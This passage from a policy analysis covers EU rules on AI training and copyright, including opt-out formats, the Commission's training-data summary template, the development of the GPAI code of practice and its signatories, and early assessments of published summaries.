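CC's text might have had some legal effect in the EU, even though a technical standard cannot create a copyright exception. A rightsholder can exclude a use from the Article 4 exception only by expressly reserving it. If the standard defines a signal as not covering malicious-content detection, a rightsholder who sends only that signal has arguably not reserved that use. However, anyone who wanted a complete opt-out could choose another format. A change to the law would be more reliable, and in October 2026 Creative Commons asked the Commission to clarify and broaden Article 3.

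### CC and Open Future on RSL

While the IETF group argued, companies built their own systems. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, launched Content Signals, an extension of robots.txt with separate signals for search, AI input and AI training. Cloudflare can also block crawlers on its network, and it was testing a system that charges them for access. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), backed mainly by American publishers and companies like Cloudflare, uses robots.txt to direct crawlers to a licence file, which can set a price for each visit or for each use in an AI answer.

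CC decided to work with RSL. Its *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*, published on 10 December 2025, the day RSL 1.0 came out, calls CC and pay-to-crawl systems "strange bedfellows" but argues that well-designed systems could give websites some leverage over powerful companies. RSL already let publishers ask for attribution alone. CC persuaded the RSL Collective to add a contribution term, based on an idea from CC signals, under which a developer makes a good-faith payment or a contribution in kind to support the works or "the broader content ecosystem". CC distinguished a contribution from a fee because the aim is to sustain what everyone shares.

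Open Future is much more sceptical. Keller argues that RSL turns access to public web pages into a transaction, which favours those with the staff and money to manage licences. RSL's documentation contains little about copyright exceptions or users' rights, and it blurs the difference between owning a copyright and running a website. Many site owners do not own the works on their sites, so a site that hosts other people's old forum posts could charge for access to them. Keller warns that RSL may therefore extend publishers' control beyond what copyright gives them, but adds that CC's support does not mean it endorses every choice in the standard.

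Both organisations fear that more of the web will close, but CC's contribution term does little to address Open Future's objection. A publisher that wants to charge per visit can ignore the term and set a price. Even an unenforceable licence can keep people out if the company that delivers a website can also block crawlers that do not pay. On the other hand, RSL existed and had supporters when the IETF's work, Open Future's preferred alternative, had stalled.

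These systems get part of their force from European law. Content Signals and RSL's optional default terms both include a statement that their restrictions are express reservations under Article 4. If this statement is a valid opt-out, a company can no longer rely on the exception and may need the licence.

### The Commission's list of protocols

The code of practice commits its signatories to respect robots.txt. They also commit to respect other machine-readable formats that a standards organisation has adopted, or that rightsholders, developers and others have generally agreed on in a process run by the EU. The Commission began that process with a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. The Commission asked about seven tools that the EU's intellectual property office had identified in May 2025, and planned two workshops before publishing an agreed list. CADE reports that the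 Commission would review the list at least every two years.

Open Future's reply, in Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), and Keller's brief show how little the seven tools offered:

| Tool | Open Future's assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| TDMRep | Refers explicitly to Article 4(3), but cannot distinguish well between uses. A limited group of mainly news publishers uses it. |
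| C2PA assertions | Mature, and can distinguish between uses, but the metadata is easy to strip. Few rightsholders use the opt-out function. |
| TDM·AI | Recognises works by fingerprint, but is not yet in use. |
| ai.txt | Apparently abandoned. |
| Do Not Train registry | Once had several million entries, but is no longer accessible. |
| JPEG Trust | Not an opt-out tool. |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Not an opt-out tool. |

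Only the first two were working opt-out tools in use, and neither was widely adopted. The consultation also left out Content Signals and RSL, which appeared after the office's study. More fundamentally, Keller thinks it is unrealistic to expect agreement on a few formats and that the effort should go into a common vocabulary. Open Future nevertheless offered to take part in the workshops.

CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by a trade association for picture agencies, reports strong disagreement in the replies. The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, did not resolve it. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), which presents the technology industry's view, reports that participants of all kinds objected and that the Commission postponed the second workshop. It says none of the seven tools is fit for purpose and raises particular concern that the Commission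 might favour TDMRep and CAWG, a format for metadata attached to individual works. It objects to such metadata mainly because people can alter or remove it and because it does not reliably show who owns a work. It argues that the matter would be better left to bodies like the IETF.

The Project also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations. The list of eligible participants did include rightsholders' associations but not developers' associations, though the Commission automatically invited every developer that had signed the code.

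In its July reply to the Parliament, the European Commission said the search for agreed formats was still under way. On 19 October Creative Commons still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs, and the Commission does not appear to have published its list of agreed formats since. For now, robots.txt is the only format the code names, but the code does not limit rightsholders to it. A publisher that uses TDMRep may therefore have a valid opt-out under Article 4(3), even though signatories have not specifically promised to look for TDMRep.

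## How much should developers disclose and promise?

A rightsholder who has opted out usually cannot tell whether a developer complied, because training takes place on the developer's own computers. CC, Communia and rightsholders' groups wanted the AI Act to make developers disclose more about their training data, but disagreed about how much detail to require.

### From the joint statement to the final Act

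The European Parliament's version of the Act required developers to publish information specifically about the copyrighted works they had used. Creative Commons, Communia and Wikimedia Europe, an association of Wikipedia's supporting organisations, responded with a statement the day before the negotiations of 24 October 2023. Other public-interest groups signed it too. Creative Commons published it as *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act*, and Communia as *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act*.

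The signatories wanted disclosure about all training data, whether or not copyright protected it. They also wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source models, because they feared only a few large companies could afford to meet heavy ones. They opposed making developers "literally list out every item", which they considered impractical and unnecessary for checking opt-outs.

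Such a list would be impractical for a dataset of billions of pages, but whether it is unnecessary depends on the rightsholder. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers from its whole site could check a list of websites for its own name, but a photographer whose pictures circulate on other people's sites could not learn much from it.

In *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes*, Creative Commons (CC) welcomed the provisional deal that negotiators reached that December. The new wording covered all training data and called for a summary of sources. CC thought developers might comply by stating that they had used data from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It was less happy that the Act applied EU copyright rules to models trained outside the EU, which could make the most restrictive rules a global standard.

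In November 2023 Communia called for more disclosure than CC's example would provide. It argued that creators should be able to assess whether developers had taken works from lawful sources and respected opt-outs. It wanted each developer to publish a list of the websites and other sources it had copied from, and a list of the opt-out formats it had obeyed. Like CC, Communia opposed a list of every item, so creators would still have to infer from the sources whether a developer had used a particular work.

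In September 2024 Communia gave the AI Office a more detailed proposal. It now asked for a weighted list of the top domains for scraped data, which is less than a list of all websites. It also wanted developers to name their licensors and to publish the date after which a new opt-out would come too late for a model. Communia said developers should not be able to withhold such basic facts by calling them trade secrets.

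### What the summary template requires

The AI Office's early outline of the template would have required developers to name only the top 10% of the domains they had scraped and their "main" or "large" datasets. Communia's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* reports that, in early 2025, civil society organisations and rightsholders wanted complete lists of domains and datasets, while developers opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets were large.

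In May 2025, Creativity Works!, a coalition that includes publishers, broadcasters and football leagues, objected to the thresholds for naming datasets. At the time, developers had to name a dataset only if it made up more than 5% of the training data. The coalition's *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025) argued that developers could get round this by splitting a dataset into smaller parts, and that such thresholds would have hidden the use of Books3, a dataset of pirated books.

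The European Commission's final *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) kept the rule that developers list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content they scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scrapes a million domains lists only 1,000. The Commission decided not to ask for details of individual works because the Act requires only a "summary".

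A developer must name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets used for the same kind of content, such as text or images. It need only describe smaller ones in general terms, though the Commission ruled out splitting datasets to avoid disclosure. An unnamed dataset can still be large. If a developer uses public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), it need not name one with 300 billion tokens, which is equivalent to three million books of 100,000 tokens each.

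Developers disclose less about data they obtained privately. For works that rightsholders have licensed commercially, the developer discloses only that it has licences and what kinds of content they cover. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about their own deals. The developer names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.

Communia got some of what it had asked for. Developers must describe their crawlers and how they behave, say when they collected the data, and state which opt-out formats they respected. They do not have to weight the domains or name their licensors.

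### Could a photographer find out?

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries will help rightsholders assess how well developers have met the conditions for lawful mining. Suppose a large developer scrapes two million domains, including a photographer's small portfolio site, and ignores the robots.txt file she uses to block AI crawlers. The developer has to name only the 200,000 domains from which it took the most content, and hers is unlikely to be among them.

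If her site is on the list, that is good evidence that the developer copied pages she had blocked only if she had blocked the whole site before the collection period began. Otherwise the developer may have copied pages that were still open to crawlers. The summary gives the months in which the whole crawl began and ended, but no date for her site. If the developer took the picture from the blog, she cannot tell from the blog's name on the list that her picture was copied.

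The domain list also leaves out public datasets that someone else compiled. A developer that uses a large public image dataset has to name it and, where possible, provide a link, but need not list the websites behind it. CC had suggested something similar for Common Crawl. Naming the dataset could even help the photographer, because she may be able to search it for her picture. But finding the picture there would not prove that the developer kept it after filtering.

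She can ask the developer directly. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used content from an unlisted domain. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not investigate individual works. She could also seek a court order for information under EU rules on enforcing intellectual property, but this may cost more than the picture is worth. In most cases, therefore, she could not tell from the summary that a developer had ignored her opt-out.

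A duty to answer such requests would help her more than a longer list of domains. ITIF, an American think tank, generally opposes restrictions on training, but its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* supports something similar. It wants disclosure to place little burden on developers, but also wants rightsholders with a good-faith suspicion to have a practical way to seek confirmation. The Parliament's proposed presumption of use would go further.

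### How the code of practice changed

The code of practice covers the Act's other copyright duty, which is to have a policy for complying with copyright law and respecting opt-outs. CC does not appear to have published its own submission on the code. Communia commented on all three drafts, so the objections described here are Communia's.

The first draft of the code appeared in November 2024. Communia's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* and its post on the third draft record most of the later changes. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the changes concerning third-party data, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the final chapter.

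| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Obey it | Obey it | Obey it |
| Other opt-out formats | Best efforts | Best efforts | Obey those that are standardised or agreed in an EU process |
| Lawful access | Reasonable efforts to ensure it | Do not bypass technical protection | Do not bypass technical protection |
| Outputs that resemble training works | Best efforts to prevent them | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Safeguards against infringing copies |
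| Private datasets from third parties | Seek assurances about copyright compliance | Seek information on whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Summary of copyright policy | Publish | Publication encouraged | Publication encouraged |

#### Opt-outs

Communia's main complaint about the first three drafts of the code was that they favoured robots.txt. In *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), Communia pointed out that the person who controls a website is often not the rightsholder, and that robots.txt is of little use for music and film, which mostly circulate outside the open web. In its full submission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it warned that the code could entrench robots.txt despite its known limitations.

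The chair of the working group replied that robots.txt was the only widely used technical solution, so it was the only one developers could firmly promise to obey. Later the chairs argued that the code could require compliance only with an international standard. Communia found this unconvincing because the copyright directive requires machine-readability and does not mention standards. Publishers and music and film groups agreed with Communia on this point. Commenting on the second draft in a joint letter published by the European Magazine Media Association, they asked the drafters not to single out robots.txt.

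The final code replaced best efforts with a firm commitment, and Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says the experts "finally answered our calls". However, until the Commission has an agreed list of formats, signatories are committed to little beyond obeying robots.txt.

Communia did not get the rules it wanted for data that developers obtain without crawling it themselves. The third draft's opt-out commitments applied only to web crawling, although a developer can also download or buy a dataset that someone else has scraped. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) and Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) both criticised this gap. The final code kept the restriction to crawling and dropped the checks on third-party datasets after every group involved had criticised them. Rightsholders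 had feared that developers would escape liability with "flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers, while Communia had wanted an exemption for freely licensed datasets.

The law still applies to datasets compiled by others, as noted in the final chapter. A developer that trains on one cannot rely on Article 4 for works whose owners have opted out. But the code's signatories have not promised to look for those opt-outs, so the code is weakest when a photographer's picture reaches the developer through a compiler like LAION.

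Communia also wanted the code to specify what developers must do after an opt-out. It argued that they should remove every copy of the work from the data used to train new models, but should not have to make finished models "unlearn" it, which it considered technically infeasible. The final code does not address this.

#### Publication

Signatories to the final code need not publish their copyright policies, even in summary. Under Measure 1.3(4), however, they commit to publishing information about their crawlers and the measures they take to respect opt-outs, and to offering automatic notice of updates. The third draft had mentioned publication only as an example of how to inform rightsholders. Communia called the final code a "missed opportunity" for transparency and said that it no longer contained any commitments to public disclosure. That criticism is right about copyright policies but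 too harsh on opt-outs.

This gives Communia much of what it asked for in the second round, which was for developers to list their crawlers and the opt-out formats they respected. Signatories must also name a contact for rightsholders and handle their complaints. The photographer can find out whether a signatory supports the format she uses and complain if it ignores her opt-out, but she still has to find the evidence.

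#### Lawful access and similar outputs

The second draft would have had developers promise "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access. Rightsholders objected that this weakened the directive, which makes lawful access an outright condition of the exception. Communia objected that it could narrow the exception, because developers would have had to take active steps, whereas they arguably meet the directive's condition by not using illegal means. Communia welcomed the replacement, a promise not to circumvent technical protection such as paywalls.

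It also objected to the first draft's use of a Commission watch list to identify pirate sites, because the list repeats untested allegations. The final code instead requires signatories to exclude sites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. Creativity Works! had called a similar definition in the third draft far too narrow.

Communia had its clearest success on outputs. The first draft encouraged developers to make their business customers prevent outputs that were "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. Communia argued that this would require filters, which cannot reliably tell an unlawful copy from a quotation or parody. For example, a generated parody of a film poster may be lawful even if it closely resembles the original.

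The code's second draft dropped the duty to police customers, and the third concentrated on models that memorise works and repeatedly reproduce them. Communia welcomed both changes. The drafters then abandoned the word "memorisation" because it has no legal definition. In the final code, signatories promise proportionate safeguards against outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner", so the promise does not cover outputs that merely resemble that content. A cautious developer might still use a filter that blocks some lawful parodies. Open-source developers need only use their documentation to warn users against infringement, since a contractual ban could conflict with their licences.

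### Who rejected the code and who signed it

On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected both the code and the template. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) calls the result a "betrayal" of the AI Act's objectives. The signatories said the Commission had largely ignored the people the copyright provisions were supposed to protect, and asked it to revisit the whole package. They used Communia's phrase, "missed opportunity", but many of them wanted much more than better disclosure. They described developers' use of their works as continuing infringement, whereas Communia defends training under Article 4.

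Some developers thought the code went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it because it believed the code restricted innovation (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" (Legal60, *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*). Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economics think tank, had also considered the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright.

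These objections help to explain why the drafters moved cautiously. Communia observed that a voluntary code can include only commitments that developers are willing to sign. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, including the copyright chapter. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was still absent from the list, as were Chinese developers.

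### The summaries published so far

Developers were slow to publish their summaries. In December 2025 Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that, since the duty began, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models without a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of the data in their models' documentation.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in the Mozilla-funded study *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five documents to assess. They scored each one on 242 measures of transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%, though the researchers were unsure whether Microsoft intended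 it as the official summary. In response to a question about whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it followed the laws on personal information.

The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much a rightsholder can learn from it. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The researchers had not yet tested their method with rightsholders. Even so, the Apertus result weakens the argument that the template is too burdensome for small developers.

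More summaries appeared as the date neared when the Commission could start imposing fines. By July 2026, the blogger Maynard had found summaries from Google, OpenAI and from Meta, which had not signed the code. When the power to fine took effect on 2 August, the AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab, where two of the January study's authors work, had trouble finding even the published summaries. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on separate pages, which the researchers found largely by accident, although the Commission requires developers to publish summaries prominently and alongside their models.

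The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page has since recorded 80 summaries and, by a preliminary count, 46 models without one. The researchers still find many summaries vague or incomplete, which limits their value to rightsholders. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine over a summary so far.
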